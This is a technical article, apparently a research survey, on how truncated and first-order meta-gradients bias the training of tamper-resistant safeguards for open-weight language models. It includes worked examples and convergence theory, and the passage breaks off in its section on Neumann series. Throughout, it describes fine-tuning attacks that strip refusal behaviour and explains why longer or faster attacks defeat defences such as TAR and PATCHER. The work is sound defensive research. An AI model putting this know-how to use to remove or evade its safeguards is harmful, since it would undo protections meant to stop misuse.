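# How truncation and first-order approximations in bilevel optimization bias safety objectives

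## Training a model to withstand later training

Bilevel optimization optimizes one objective whose value depends on the result of another optimization. Machine-learning researchers use it to choose learning rates, weight training data and find starting points from which a network learns new tasks quickly. More recently, safety researchers have used it to train language models whose safeguards are meant to survive further training by somebody else. The exact calculation is usually too computationally demanding for large models, so developers simulate only a short stretch of the later training and drop some of the derivatives. These shortcuts may leave the finished model open to attacks that train it for longer than the simulation did.

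If a developer trains a language model to refuse requests for help with biological weapons and then publishes its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, anyone who downloads them can train the model further on their own data. This is called fine-tuning, and it is harmful when it removes the safety behaviour, whether on purpose or by accident. *TamperBench* (2026), a test suite for models with public weights, covers both benign and malicious cases. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) assume an attacker with full access to the weights but limited computing power. The attacker can run, say, 500 fine-tuning steps, but can't use a significant fraction of the computing power that went into the original training, since anyone with that much could train a model without safeguards. Ordinary refusal training stops working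 after a handful of fine-tuning steps.

The attacker has the advantage of moving second. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) points out that the developer commits to a defence before release, and the attacker then inspects the weights and decides how long to train. The developer needs a durable safeguard, meaning one that survives later changes to the weights.

### The attack as an inner loop

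Training lowers a loss, a number that measures how far a network's outputs are from the desired ones. The gradient of the loss lists, for each weight, how fast the loss rises as that weight rises. Gradient descent moves all the weights a small distance against the gradient, computes a new gradient there, and repeats. Write $\theta$ for the released weights, $\phi_t$ for the weights after $t$ steps of the attack, $L_{\text{att}}$ for the attacker's loss (low when the model complies with harmful requests) and $\alpha$ for the step size, or learning rate. The attack is then

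$$\phi_0=\theta,\qquad \phi_{t+1}=\phi_t-\alpha\,\nabla L_{\text{att}}(\phi_t),\qquad t=0,\dots,T-1.$$

This is the inner loop, and $T$ is the attack budget. A real attacker would draw a fresh batch of data at each step and probably use Adam, an optimizer that rescales each weight's step with running averages of past gradients, but neither changes the structure of the problem.

The outer loop is the developer's own training, which looks for released weights that minimize

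$$F_T(\theta)=L_{\text{safe}}\big(\phi_T(\theta)\big)+\lambda\,L_{\text{use}}(\theta).$$

Here $L_{\text{safe}}$ measures how unsafe the model is after the attack, $L_{\text{use}}$ measures how badly the released model does on ordinary tasks, and the positive number $\lambda$ sets their relative weight. The usefulness term is needed because the developer could otherwise make the model perfectly resistant to tampering by overwriting its weights with noise. Of the fifteen recent defences that Zloczower and colleagues surveyed, six include a simulated attack in the training objective in roughly this way.

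To lower $F_T$ by gradient descent, the developer has to know how a small change to $\theta$ alters the safety loss $T$ steps later. That gradient, taken through the inner loop, is the meta-gradient. It involves the Hessian $H_t$, the table of second derivatives of the attacker's loss at $\phi_t$, whose entries give the rate at which the gradient for one weight changes as another weight changes. If someone nudges $\phi_t$ by a small vector $\delta$, the next point $\phi_{t+1}$ moves by $(I-\alpha H_t)\,\delta$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. Chaining the steps together gives

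$$\nabla_\theta L_{\text{safe}}(\phi_T)=(I-\alpha H_0)(I-\alpha H_1)\cdots(I-\alpha H_{T-1})\,s_T,\qquad s_T=\nabla L_{\text{safe}}(\phi_T),$$

which is the product that Nichol, Achiam and Schulman (2018), in *On First-Order Meta-Learning Algorithms*, derive for learning a starting point. Each factor describes what one attack step does to the developer's nudge. Take a direction in which the attacker's loss has curvature $h$. When $\alpha h$ is close to 1 the step wipes the nudge out, when $h$ is zero the nudge survives intact, and when $h$ is negative the nudge grows.

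### What the exact calculation costs

For a model with 8 billion weights, a single Hessian has 64 billion billion entries, so nobody stores it in full. Automatic differentiation software can multiply a Hessian by a vector without forming the matrix. *Scalable Meta-Learning via Mixed-Mode Differentiation* (Kemaev, Calian et al., 2025) explains that these products take little compute. Memory is the harder problem, because the standard method works backwards from the last attack step and needs the attack's weights and optimizer state at each step.

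By the accounting in *MegaTrain* (2026), ordinary training with Adam takes at least 12 bytes per weight: 2 for the weight, 2 for its gradient and 8 for Adam's running averages. A snapshot of one attack step can omit the gradient, which leaves 10 bytes per weight, or 80 gigabytes for an 8-billion-weight model. Tamirisa and colleagues trained a model of that size on eight accelerators with 640 gigabytes of memory in total, which eight snapshots would fill. Snapshots for a 64-step attack would need about 5 terabytes, and those for a 1,000-step attack about 80. The network's intermediate values, its activations, need further memory. Kemaev and colleagues estimate that for models of a billion weights or more, the default implementation exceeds any available memory by more than a factor of ten. Their own method greatly reduces the memory needed for activations, but their main comparison of tasks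 still used inner loops of only two, four and eight steps.

Exact meta-gradients over long runs are nevertheless possible. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*, keep a few snapshots of the training run and regenerate the others by rerunning training from the nearest one. In the simplest version of their scheme, a 1,000-step inner loop needs roughly 20 snapshots instead of 1,000, but the developer has to run the loop about 11 times at every outer update. Over 750 outer updates, the number in the main experiments of Tamirisa and colleagues, this adds up to some 8 million training steps, compared with 48,000 for simulating a 64-step attack once per update.

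Even a developer with enough compute to calculate exact meta-gradients may not get useful ones. Engstrom and colleagues found that exact meta-gradients of standard training routines were often infinite and generally unhelpful, and they had to redesign the routines to get useful gradients. A developer can redesign a simulated attack in the same way, but a real attacker does not have to use the redesigned version.

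Rajeswaran, Finn and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-Learning with Implicit Gradients*, compute the meta-gradient from the endpoint of the inner loop, without using the path that led there, so memory does not grow with the loop's length. Their formula requires an inner loop that nearly solves its optimization problem and includes a penalty for moving away from the starting weights. The penalty suits a learner who has little data and wants to avoid overfitting, but it is a poor model of an attacker, who gains nothing by staying close to $\theta$.

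### Settings and starting weights

The product above applies when the outer variable is the inner loop's starting weights. In much of the research on bilevel optimization, the outer variable is instead a setting of the inner loop, such as a learning rate or the weight given to each training example. Kemaev and colleagues benchmark all three kinds of outer variable, and the differences between them matter for every result about approximation error.

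A setting $\eta$ acts at every step. Its meta-gradient is therefore a sum with one term per step,

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} B_t\,(I-\alpha H_t)\cdots(I-\alpha H_{T-1})\,s_T,$$

where $B_t$ is the direct effect of $\eta$ on the update at step $t$, and the last term is simply $B_T\,s_T$. Even if the early terms fade, the late ones remain. The starting weights act once, before the first step, and their whole influence has to pass through all $T$ factors. Rajeswaran and colleagues observe that this influence "shrinks and vanishes" as the number of inner steps grows. That is the normal outcome where the inner loss curves upwards in every direction; flat or downward-curving directions can preserve the influence or magnify it, and a durable safeguard would have to depend on such directions.

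Most safety uses involve the starting weights $\theta$, because those are all the developer controls once the model is public. Learned optimizers, which are update rules with their own trained parameters, count as settings because the rule acts at every step. Good results with one kind of variable are therefore weak evidence about the other.

The idea of optimizing starting weights through later fine-tuning owes much to *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks* (Finn, Abbeel and Levine, 2017). Its method, MAML, searches for weights from which a few gradient steps on a few examples produce good performance on a new task. In hardening, the developer instead searches for weights from which the attacker's steps achieve as little as possible.

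### Three shortcuts on a two-step attack

Writers on the subject often run three different economies together. An attack of two steps is enough to separate them:

$$\phi_1=\theta-\alpha\nabla L_{\text{att}}(\theta),\qquad \phi_2=\phi_1-\alpha\nabla L_{\text{att}}(\phi_1).$$

The exact meta-gradient is $(I-\alpha H_0)(I-\alpha H_1)\,s_2$.

A short-horizon objective measures safety too early. The developer simulates an attack of $K$ steps, with $K$ much smaller than $T$, and evaluates the safety loss after the last simulated step. With $K=1$, the developer computes $(I-\alpha H_0)\,s_1$, where $s_1$ is the gradient of the safety loss at $\phi_1$. This is the exact gradient of $F_1$ but not of $F_2$, because the objective omits the second attack step. Wu, Ren and colleagues (2018) coined the term "short-horizon bias" while studying learning rates. In *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic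 Meta-Optimization*, they attribute the practice to the computation required, since an outer loop may need thousands of updates and each one reruns the whole inner loop.

With truncated differentiation, the developer runs both steps, measures safety at $\phi_2$, and computes derivatives only through the last step. For a setting $\eta$, this keeps $B_2\,s_2$ and discards $B_1(I-\alpha H_1)\,s_2$. Shaban, Cheng and colleagues (2018) analyse this method in *Truncated Back-propagation for Bilevel Optimization*. Its memory use grows only with the number of steps differentiated, which they call $K$. This is different from the simulated attack length, which in this example is the full two steps. If the method is applied literally to the starting weights $\theta$, the safety term contributes no gradient, because $\theta$ enters before the first step, outside the differentiated stretch. A developer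 can fix this by treating $\phi_1$ as $\theta$ plus a constant, which gives $(I-\alpha H_1)\,s_2$.

The first-order approximation extends that assumption to the whole attack. The developer runs both steps, computes $s_2$ at the attacked weights, and applies it directly to $\theta$, as if the inner loop had only added a constant to the weights. Both factors become the identity, so all second derivatives disappear. The attack still affects the update, because $s_2$ depends on where the attack ended, but the developer loses the information about how a different $\theta$ would have changed the attack's course. In return, the developer needs no snapshots, and memory use need not grow with the length of the attack. Computing time still grows with every simulated step, so developers who use the first-order approximation tend to keep $K$ small as well. TAR, the defence of Tamirisa and colleagues,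 uses the approximation with 64 simulated steps.

For example, suppose a model has a single weight $\phi$, the attacker's loss is $\tfrac12\phi^2$, the safety loss is $\tfrac12(\phi-1)^2$, and the step size is 0.5. Each attack step then halves the weight, so two steps starting from $\theta=1$ take it to 0.5 and then 0.25.

| Method | Attack steps run | Steps differentiated | Gradient at θ = 1 | Value of θ at which the gradient is zero |
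|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 2 | 2 | −0.1875 | 4 |
| Short-horizon objective, K = 1 | 1 | 1 | −0.25 | 2 |
| Truncated differentiation, with the constant assumption | 2 | 1 | −0.375 | 4 |
| First-order approximation | 2 | 0 | −0.75 | 4 |

A developer who optimizes the one-step objective stops at $\theta=2$. A one-step attack on that model ends at the safe value of 1, but a two-step attack moves it past that value to 0.5. Further outer training doesn't help because the one-step objective is already at its minimum. The other two shortcuts give gradients of the wrong size but still lead to the correct solution.

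The approximations work well only when the objective leaves out usefulness. With a usefulness loss of $\tfrac12(\theta-1)^2$ and $\lambda=1$, the exact method settles at $\theta \approx 1.18$, while the first-order approximation settles at $\theta = 1.6$. The approximation overstates how much $\theta$ controls the attacked weight, so the developer gives up more usefulness than the true objective warrants. In a model with billions of weights and a different curvature in each direction, the error can change the gradient's direction as well as its size. How large these errors become is a theoretical question.

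### The question in testable form

In early work, Finn and colleagues found that the first-order approximation performed nearly as well as full MAML on a standard image-classification benchmark, as Nichol and colleagues recount. That benchmark measures performance after a few steps of learning, so the simulated run and the real one are of similar length. Wu and colleagues note that short-horizon bias is by definition not an issue in such few-shot problems. When a model's weights are released, however, the attacker chooses $T$. Booster and CTRAP, two of the defences that Zloczower and colleagues attacked, simulate a single harmful step during training, whereas the attack ran for 3,375 steps.

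In *Bilevel Optimization and Generalization*, a lecture for graduate students, Grosse (2022) describes the general problem as whether a solution generalizes "to unrolling the inner optimization for much longer". For safeguards, the question is whether truncation and first-order approximations, given a fixed amount of training compute, produce protection that holds for about $K$ steps and fails well before $T$. A direct test would harden copies of one model with different values of $K$, attack each copy in the same way, and record the step at which the safeguard fails. If that step rises in proportion to $K$ and stays near it, the short horizon is probably the cause. If the safeguards last many times longer than $K$, whatever the value of $K$, that would be evidence against this explanation.

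Training cost has to stay fixed because a longer simulated attack leaves fewer outer updates for the same money. The attack's learning rate, batch size and data also have to stay fixed, since 1,000 gentle steps may do less damage than 100 aggressive ones. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), which compiles the fine-tuning attacks in earlier work, warns that such differences make papers hard to compare. An experimenter could isolate the effect of dropping derivatives by holding $K$ constant and comparing exact with first-order meta-gradients.

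The most important control, and the hardest to run, is a model hardened against all $T$ steps with exact meta-gradients. If that model also fails before $T$, truncation and first-order approximation are not the cause. Either the outer loop cannot find durable weights, or no useful model has them.

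## Theory: the error from stopping early and from dropping second derivatives

The exact meta-gradient with respect to the starting weights is a product of matrices, one for each step of the attack. Each approximation drops some of these matrices, and some approximations also evaluate safety at the wrong point. The resulting error depends mainly on the curvature of the attacker's loss along the attack's path.

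### The product of step matrices

Write $A_t=I-\alpha H_t$ for the step matrix, the factor that each attack step contributes. The product given earlier is then

$$\nabla_\theta L_{\text{safe}}(\phi_T)=A_0A_1\cdots A_{T-1}\,s_T .$$

It is the transpose of $d\phi_T/d\theta=A_{T-1}\cdots A_0$ applied to the safety gradient $s_T$. Hessians are symmetric, so transposing only reverses the order.

The shortcuts from the two-step example also apply to longer attacks. A short-horizon objective with exact derivatives gives $A_0\cdots A_{K-1}\,s_K$, which lacks the last $T-K$ matrices and uses the safety gradient at $\phi_K$. Truncated differentiation through the last $m$ steps, with the constant assumption, gives $A_{T-m}\cdots A_{T-1}\,s_T$, which uses the correct safety gradient but lacks the early matrices. A developer who simulates $K$ steps and applies the first-order approximation gets only $s_K$.

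### A worked example with one curvature

As an illustration, take a single direction in which the attacker's loss is $\tfrac12h(\phi-a)^2$. The attack pulls the weight towards $a$, and the developer has tried to protect the model by placing the weight somewhere else. Each step multiplies the remaining distance by $1-\alpha h$, so

$$\phi_t-a=(1-\alpha h)^t(\theta-a).$$

With $\alpha=0.1$ and $h=0.05$, about 73% of the developer's displacement remains after 64 steps and 0.7% after 1,000, so a developer who stops the simulation at step 64 sees mostly intact protection. The first-order approximation sets the remaining fraction to 1 at every $t$, which overstates the developer's influence by a factor of 1.4 at step 64 and 150 at step 1,000.

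| Curvature h | Exact factor, 1,000 steps | Exact factor, 64 steps | First-order factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.05 | 147 | 1.38 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.005 | 0.61 | 0.97 | 1 |
| 0.05 | 0.007 | 0.73 | 1 |
| 0.5 | below 0.0001 | 0.04 | 1 |

For small $\alpha h$ the factor is close to $e^{-\alpha ht}$, so a displacement survives $t$ steps if $h$ is well below $1/(\alpha t)$ and disappears if $h$ is well above it. This gives a band of curvatures,

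$$\frac{1}{\alpha T}\;\lesssim\;h\;\lesssim\;\frac{1}{\alpha K},$$

in which a short simulation credits protection that the long attack removes. In the example the band runs from 0.01 to about 0.16. The gap is widest near $h=0.03$, where 83% of the displacement survives the simulation and 5% survives the attack. Doubling $K$ halves the upper end of the band and leaves the lower end where it was. An attacker can also extend the band downwards without taking any more steps, because doubling the learning rate has nearly the same effect as doubling $T$.

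Over much of the band, exact derivatives would correct little of the error from a short simulation. At $h=0.05$ they lower the factor from 1 to 0.73, but the correct value is 0.007. They matter more at higher curvatures, where even the simulated attack undoes the displacement. At $h=0.5$ the exact 64-step gradient is 4% of the first-order gradient, while a first-order developer keeps updating the weight at full strength with almost no effect. Those updates can reduce usefulness, as in the earlier two-step example.

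Where the curvature is negative, the first-order factor is too small. Near the top of a ridge in the attacker's loss, a small displacement determines which side the attack descends, and each step magnifies that displacement. With $h=-0.05$, it grows by 38% in 64 steps and 147-fold in 1,000. Such directions might offer durable protection for the smallest displacement, and truncation and the first-order approximation both undervalue them. The 147-fold figure is extreme, since a real attack would normally leave the ridge long before step 1,000 and enter a region with different curvature.

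Although a short horizon overvalues a starting point whose benefits fade slowly, it undervalues a setting whose benefits arrive slowly. Suppose the developer controls the target $a$ instead of the starting weight. Each step then contributes $\alpha h$ to the setting's influence, and after $K$ steps the total is $1-(1-\alpha h)^K$. At $h=0.05$, a 64-step run captures 27% of the long-run effect.

In a real network the Hessian changes along the path and its directions mix, so the product doesn't split into separate numbers like these. The error still grows with learning rate × curvature × number of steps, and most of the general theorems below contain some version of that quantity.

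### Which half of the gradient the first-order method keeps

For a short, gentle attack, the product can be expanded in powers of the step size. Nichol and colleagues did this for meta-learning, and their calculation carries over to an attack. Write $g_a$ and $g_s$ for the gradients of the attacker's loss and the safety loss at the released weights, and $H_a$ and $H_s$ for the corresponding Hessians. After $K$ steps the exact meta-gradient is

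$$g_s-\alpha K\,(H_s g_a+H_a g_s)+O(\alpha^2),$$

while the first-order approximation gives

$$g_s-\alpha K\,H_s g_a+O(\alpha^2).$$

The bracket in the exact version is the gradient of the inner product $g_a\cdot g_s$. The inner product is negative when a step that helps the attacker makes the model less safe, so the exact method pushes it up. The term $H_s g_a$ does this by changing how the safety loss responds to the attacker's steps, and $H_a g_s$ does it by changing the steps themselves. The first-order method keeps only $H_s g_a$, so at this order it has no information about how to change the attacker's steps.

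Dropping second derivatives does less harm in the setting Nichol and colleagues studied. Their inner and outer losses are random batches from the same task, so the two terms are equal on average. The first-order method then promotes the same alignment of gradients with half the weight, using a coefficient of $(k-1)\alpha$ instead of $2(k-1)\alpha$ for $k$ batches. This may partly explain why it worked so well on few-shot benchmarks. An attacker's loss and a developer's safety loss aren't interchangeable in this way. The two terms coincide if the safety loss is the negative of the attacker's loss on the same data, but for most other choices they can point in different directions.

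Nichol and colleagues note that the expansion holds only when the step size times the number of steps is small. In the worked example, that product is 6.4 for the simulation and 100 for the attack. At a curvature of 0.05, the expansion predicts that 68% of a displacement will survive the simulation, close to the true 73%, but that −400% will survive the 1,000-step attack.

### Convergence theorems

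Shaban and colleagues bound the error of truncated differentiation when the inner loss is strongly convex, meaning that its curvature is at least some $\mu>0$ in every direction. For gradient descent with a sufficiently small step size, differentiating through the last $m$ steps leaves an error of at most

$$\frac{(1-\alpha\mu)^m}{\alpha\mu}\,\|s_T\|\,M_B,$$

where $M_B$ is the largest direct effect of the setting on any of the omitted steps. The error shrinks exponentially in $m$, so a modest number of steps gives a good gradient. If the loss is strongly convex only around the final stretch, the bound acquires a factor of $2^{T-m+1}$. Outside the convex region a step matrix can double a vector's length, so each omitted step may double the possible error. For a long run of which the software differentiates only a small part, this version places almost no limit on the error.

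They also prove that, under further conditions, even a one-step derivative leads the outer loop to an exact stationary point, where the true meta-gradient is zero. One condition is that the outer objective's direct dependence on the setting does not interfere with its dependence through the inner loop. They construct a problem that violates only this condition, and the truncated method fails to converge to a stationary point on it. The condition holds automatically when a setting affects the outcome only through training, but it can fail for a hardening objective, because the usefulness loss $L_{\text{use}}(\theta)$ depends directly on the outer variable and often conflicts with durability.

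Their experiments suggest that a biased gradient can still be good enough. In one experiment, 5,000 settings weighted the training examples of a digit classifier, and half of the examples had corrupted labels. Truncation did not drive the true meta-gradient to zero, although the problem met nearly all the theorem's assumptions. Test accuracy was still 87.5% with one differentiated step, compared with 88.3% with all 100. In another experiment, on recognizing handwritten characters from a single example, the error shrank exponentially with $m$ when the inner loss included a penalty for moving away from a reference point. Without the penalty the exponential decay disappeared, which suggests that it depends on the convexity assumption.

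The main result on the first-order approximation comes from *On the Convergence Theory of Gradient-Based Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning Algorithms* (Fallah, Mokhtari and Ozdaglar, 2019), which allows non-convex losses but studies an inner loop of one step. Its assumptions include limits on how fast the gradients and Hessians change, and a limit $\sigma$ on how far the gradients of individual tasks typically stray from their average. With large enough batches, exact MAML can make the meta-gradient as small as desired. For the first-order version, the paper guarantees only that the meta-gradient falls to a level proportional to $\alpha\sigma$, however long the outer loop runs and however much data it uses.

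An upper bound like this doesn't show that the error actually occurs, so they also solve a case exactly. When every task has a quadratic loss, both methods converge to a weighted average of the tasks' optima, but the weights differ. In one dimension, a task with curvature $h$ gets weight $(1-\alpha h)^2h$ under the exact method and $(1-\alpha h)h$ under the first-order one. Suppose one task has curvature 1 and its optimum at 0, a second has curvature 0.2 and its optimum at 1, and the step size is 0.5. The exact method converges to 0.39 and the first-order method to 0.26. Ordinary training on both tasks, with no inner loop, would give 0.17, so the first-order result is closer to ordinary training than to the correct solution.

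Fallah and colleagues found the same pattern in a small matrix-factorization problem. With exact gradients, the first-order method stopped at a visibly higher error than the other methods. Noisy gradients hid this difference when the tasks were similar, but not when they were less similar. In hardening, each attack corresponds to a task, so the approximation should do the most harm when one model has to withstand many dissimilar attacks. The theorem doesn't strictly cover that case, because it uses the same loss in the inner and outer loops and allows only one inner step.

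They offer a remedy that needs no second derivatives. The product of a Hessian and a vector $v$ is approximately

$$\frac{\nabla L(\phi+\delta v)-\nabla L(\phi-\delta v)}{2\delta}$$

for a small number $\delta$. Two extra gradients replace each Hessian product, and the method recovers the convergence guarantee of exact MAML. In a longer attack the developer would need such a pair for every step, and would still have to store or recompute the weights at each one. The remedy avoids second-derivative software but not the memory problem described earlier.

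### Durability requires non-convexity or a limited budget

The theorems for strongly convex inner problems give false comfort about starting weights. If every curvature lies between $\mu>0$ and $1/\alpha$, then each step matrix shortens every vector by at least the factor $1-\alpha\mu$, and

$$\|\nabla_\theta L_{\text{safe}}(\phi_T)\|\le(1-\alpha\mu)^T\,\|s_T\| .$$

Under strong convexity, truncation is accurate for hyperparameters because the inner loop's early steps have little effect on its endpoint. The starting weights have even less effect, which is the vanishing influence that Rajeswaran and colleagues observed. An attacker with a strongly convex loss and unlimited time reaches the same endpoint from any released model. No safeguard in the weights can be durable under those conditions, and a more accurate gradient would only make that clearer.

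Durability must therefore come from a limited attack budget or from non-convexity. With a limited budget, the developer looks for directions in which $\alpha hT$ is small, so that the attack runs out of steps before it undoes the protection. A non-convex loss may have separate valleys with different endpoints, in addition to the flat directions mentioned earlier.

Separate valleys create a difficulty for exact gradients too. In a second example, the attacker's loss is $\tfrac14\phi^4-\tfrac12\phi^2$, which has valleys at $-1$ and $1$ and a ridge at 0. The model is unsafe in the left valley and safe in the right one, the safety loss is $\tfrac12(\phi-1)^2$, and the step size is again 0.1. From a released weight of $-0.5$, the attack converges to $-1$. After 64 steps, the derivative of the endpoint with respect to the start is below 0.00001, because every nearby start also leads to $-1$. On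 top of the ridge, the same derivative is about 450. A developer using exact gradients would therefore get gradients near zero over most of the range and very large ones in a narrow strip around the ridge.

The first-order approximation does better here. It takes the safety gradient at $-1$, applies it at full size to $\theta$, and keeps moving the released weight to the right until it crosses the ridge. The simulated attack then ends in the safe valley, and the updates nearly stop. The protection is weak because the weight is only just past the ridge, and noise in an attacker's batches could push it back. In a network with billions of weights, the safety gradient may not point across a ridge at all. Still, the example shows that a more accurate meta-gradient does not always give a more durable model.

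### A bound for simulated attacks

The closest the theory comes to the hardening problem is a pair of propositions in *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026). The paper introduces PATCHER, a defence that simulates a long attack and reuses the resulting change in the weights for many defence updates. Its theory compares the gradient that a developer uses, $s_K$, with the exact gradient for a $T$-step attack. The relative error is

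$$e=\frac{\|s_K-\nabla_\theta L_{\text{safe}}(\phi_T)\|}{\|\nabla_\theta L_{\text{safe}}(\phi_T)\|}.$$

When $e$ is below 1, a sufficiently small defence step is certain to reduce the safety loss after the real attack.

The first proposition assumes that the attacker uses plain gradient descent, with the same data and learning rate as the simulation. The curvature of the attacker's loss must not exceed $M_-$ in magnitude, and that of the safety loss must not exceed $M_+$. Between steps $K$ and $T$, the attacker's gradient may be at most $G$ times as long as the safety gradient. Finally, $\alpha M_-$ and $\alpha M_+G$ must both be below 1. Then

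$$e\le\alpha\big(M_-T+M_+G\,(T-K)\big)+O(\alpha^2).$$

The term $\alpha M_-T$ comes from dropping second derivatives, and $\alpha M_+G(T-K)$ comes from stopping early. Lengthening the simulation reduces only the second term, so for a developer who uses a first-order approximation, the bound still grows with the length of the attack even when $K=T$.

The notation $O(\alpha^2)$ hides a strong assumption. The formula describes what happens as the learning rate goes to zero while the number of steps stays fixed, so it becomes accurate as the attack stops moving the model. The paper's proof contains a version without this simplification:

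$$e\le(1-\alpha M_-)^{-T}(1-\alpha M_+G)^{-(T-K)}-1 .$$

The table puts realistic numbers into both versions to show where they differ, setting $M_-$ and $M_+G$ to a common value $M$. PATCHER's main experiments used a learning rate of 0.00001, 300 simulated steps and 2,000 attack steps.

| M | Small-step formula, K = 300 | Full bound, K = 300 | Full bound, K = 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.037 | 0.038 | 0.020 |
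| 10 | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.22 |
| 100 | 3.7 | 40 | 6.4 |
| 1,000 | 37 | about 10¹⁶ | about 5 × 10⁸ |

The full bound stays below 1 only if $M$ is under about 17 for one simulated step, 19 for 300 steps, or 35 for all 2,000. The assumptions permit values of $M$ up to 100,000. By this measure, going from 1 step to 300 gains almost nothing, but PATCHER's experiments found a rapid improvement between 50 and 300 steps. The proposition can't account for the size of that improvement.

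The experiments also used AdamW rather than plain gradient descent. AdamW divides each weight's step by the typical size of its gradient, so a weight whose gradient is usually around 0.001 moves roughly as it would under plain gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.01, a thousand times the nominal value. For such weights the thresholds would fall by the same factor, to around 0.02 or 0.03. The small-step assumption probably fails for a realistic attack on a language model, unless the loss is unusually flat along the whole path.

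The error can be smaller than the full bound, but in the one-dimensional example the two are equal. When $h=0.05$ and the first-order approximation is used with all 1,000 steps simulated, the relative error is 149, while the small-step formula gives 5. The gradient still has the correct sign, so gradient descent would move the weight the right way. When the error is above 1, the update is no longer guaranteed to help, but it is not necessarily harmful. It becomes harmful when the factors differ greatly between directions, because the first-order method then makes most of its changes where the attack will erase them.

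The second proposition covers reusing one simulated attack for $k$ defence updates, assuming that $K=T$. Reuse adds an error term $\alpha^2M_-M_+Tk$, which the paper describes as second-order and therefore minor. This term is the main error $\alpha M_-T$ multiplied by $\alpha M_+k$. With the default of 1,000 reuses, the multiplier is $0.01M_+$. Reuse therefore adds little error if $M_+$ is well below 100, but if $M_+$ is above 100, the added error can exceed the error from the first-order approximation itself.

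### When longer unrolls give worse gradients

Truncation may be worthwhile even when compute is plentiful. In *Gradients are Not All You Need*, Metz, Freeman and colleagues (2021) trace a common failure of derivatives taken through many steps to the product of step matrices. If the matrices repeatedly stretch some direction, the product grows exponentially with the number of steps. The derivative is still correct, but the loss surface is so jagged that the derivative is of little use for choosing an update.

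They demonstrated this on a learned optimizer that trained a small digit classifier. With few inner steps, the outer loss changed smoothly as they varied the optimizer's parameters along a line. With more steps, it developed regions of very high curvature, even though they had fixed the data and removed all randomness. Averaging the loss over small random perturbations of the parameters made it smooth again, but the variance of the meta-gradient still grew exponentially with the number of steps at some parameter values, and only modestly at others. They had picked the clearest case out of ten candidates, and many random directions gave flat, well-behaved surfaces, so the failure does not always occur.

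Averaging more samples reduces the error slowly, since the typical error falls only with the square root of their number. Metz and colleagues point out that it can be better to estimate the gradient without derivatives, by perturbing the parameters at random and measuring how the final loss changes. If the loss is bounded, the gradient of the smoothed loss (the average over these perturbations) is also bounded, whatever happens in the inner loop. Persistent evolution strategies, which researchers use to train learned optimizers, is one such method. These estimates get worse as the number of parameters rises, which makes them unattractive for hardening models with billions of weights. Very small learning rates can also restore stability, but a real attacker has no reason to use one.

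Truncation directly limits how much the product of step matrices can stretch a vector. If no curvature exceeds $M$ in magnitude, a product of $m$ matrices can stretch it by at most $(1+\alpha M)^m$, and this bound shrinks as $m$ decreases. But truncation also introduces the biases described above. The best truncation length therefore balances bias against variance, and it may well be shorter than the attack.

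Mehmood, Knoll and Ochs (2026), in *Understanding the Curse of Unrolling*, analyse a different problem, which affects even well-behaved inner loops. Suppose that the inner loop shrinks its distance to a unique solution by a factor of at least $\rho<1$ per step, and that the developer wants to know how the solution depends on a setting. Differentiating through $k$ steps gives an estimate, whose error they bound by

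$$\rho^k\,\dot e_0+k\,\rho^{k-1}\,\Gamma\,e_0 .$$

Here $e_0$ is the initial distance from the solution, $\dot e_0$ is the initial error in the derivative, and $\Gamma$ depends on how quickly the step's derivatives change from point to point. With $\rho=0.995$, the rate in the worked example, the factor $k\rho^{k-1}$ rises from 1 at step 1 to a peak of about 74 near step 200, and doesn't fall back to 1 until about step 1,450. The weights approach the solution throughout, but the derivative estimate may get worse before it improves. The formula is an upper bound, so it allows this but doesn't prove it will happen.

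The cause is that early derivatives are computed at points far from the solution. If the developer runs $r$ steps without differentiating and then starts the derivative, the troublesome term shrinks by a further factor of $\rho^r$. Computing a derivative backwards through a step takes three to four times as much compute as the step itself, so the developer can use the saved compute for a longer run. In an example from Mehmood and colleagues, the compute needed for 500 fully differentiated steps is also enough for 800 steps of which only the last 400 are differentiated.

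This result supports truncation for settings, but it has little bearing on hardening. The error in the curse of unrolling is the distance from the derivative of the converged solution. For an attack of $T$ steps, a developer wants the derivative after $T$ steps, and differentiating through all of them gives it exactly. Under the contraction that Mehmood and colleagues assume, the converged solution doesn't depend on the starting weights. They also recommend warm-starting, in which each inner run begins where the previous one ended, but a simulated attack that began there would no longer start from the weights that the developer will release.

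### Implicit differentiation

The endpoint formula of Rajeswaran and colleagues is a case of implicit differentiation. At a solution $\phi^*$ of the inner problem the gradient is zero, and it must stay zero as the setting $\eta$ changes. Differentiating that condition gives

$$\frac{d\phi^*}{d\eta}=-H^{-1}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial\eta}\nabla L(\phi^*,\eta),$$

where $L$ is the inner loss and $H$ its Hessian at the solution. The developer can use any optimizer to reach $\phi^*$, but the solution has to be isolated and its Hessian invertible. Shaban and colleagues warn that when the solution is only approximate, the formula offers no control over the error and may not even give a direction of improvement.

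The starting weights don't appear in the formula, so its answer for them is zero. The method of Rajeswaran and colleagues, known as iMAML, brings them back through its penalty for moving away from $\theta$. With $\tfrac{c}{2}\|\phi-\theta\|^2$ added to the inner loss, differentiating the new condition gives

$$\frac{d\phi^*}{d\theta}=\Big(I+\frac{1}{c}H\Big)^{-1}.$$

In a direction of curvature $h$, a fraction $c/(c+h)$ of the developer's displacement survives. The penalty can stand in for a limited attack budget because a displacement mostly survives when $h$ is well below $c$. To imitate 1,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.1, a developer might set $c=0.01$. At $h=0.05$ the formula then gives 17% survival, compared with 73% for a 64-step simulation and 0.7% for the actual attack. The penalty is therefore more accurate than the short simulation, but it still overestimates survival by a factor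 of 25. As Fallah and colleagues describe it, the convergence proof for iMAML requires the penalized loss to be strongly convex. The penalty must therefore outweigh the most negative curvature in the attacker's loss. In a non-convex network that could require a large $c$, which would correspond to a very short attack.

### Neumann series

Even with the formula in hand, nobody can invert the Hessian of a large network directly. The usual substitute is the Neumann series,

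$$H^{-1}=\alpha\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}(I-\alpha H)^k ,$$

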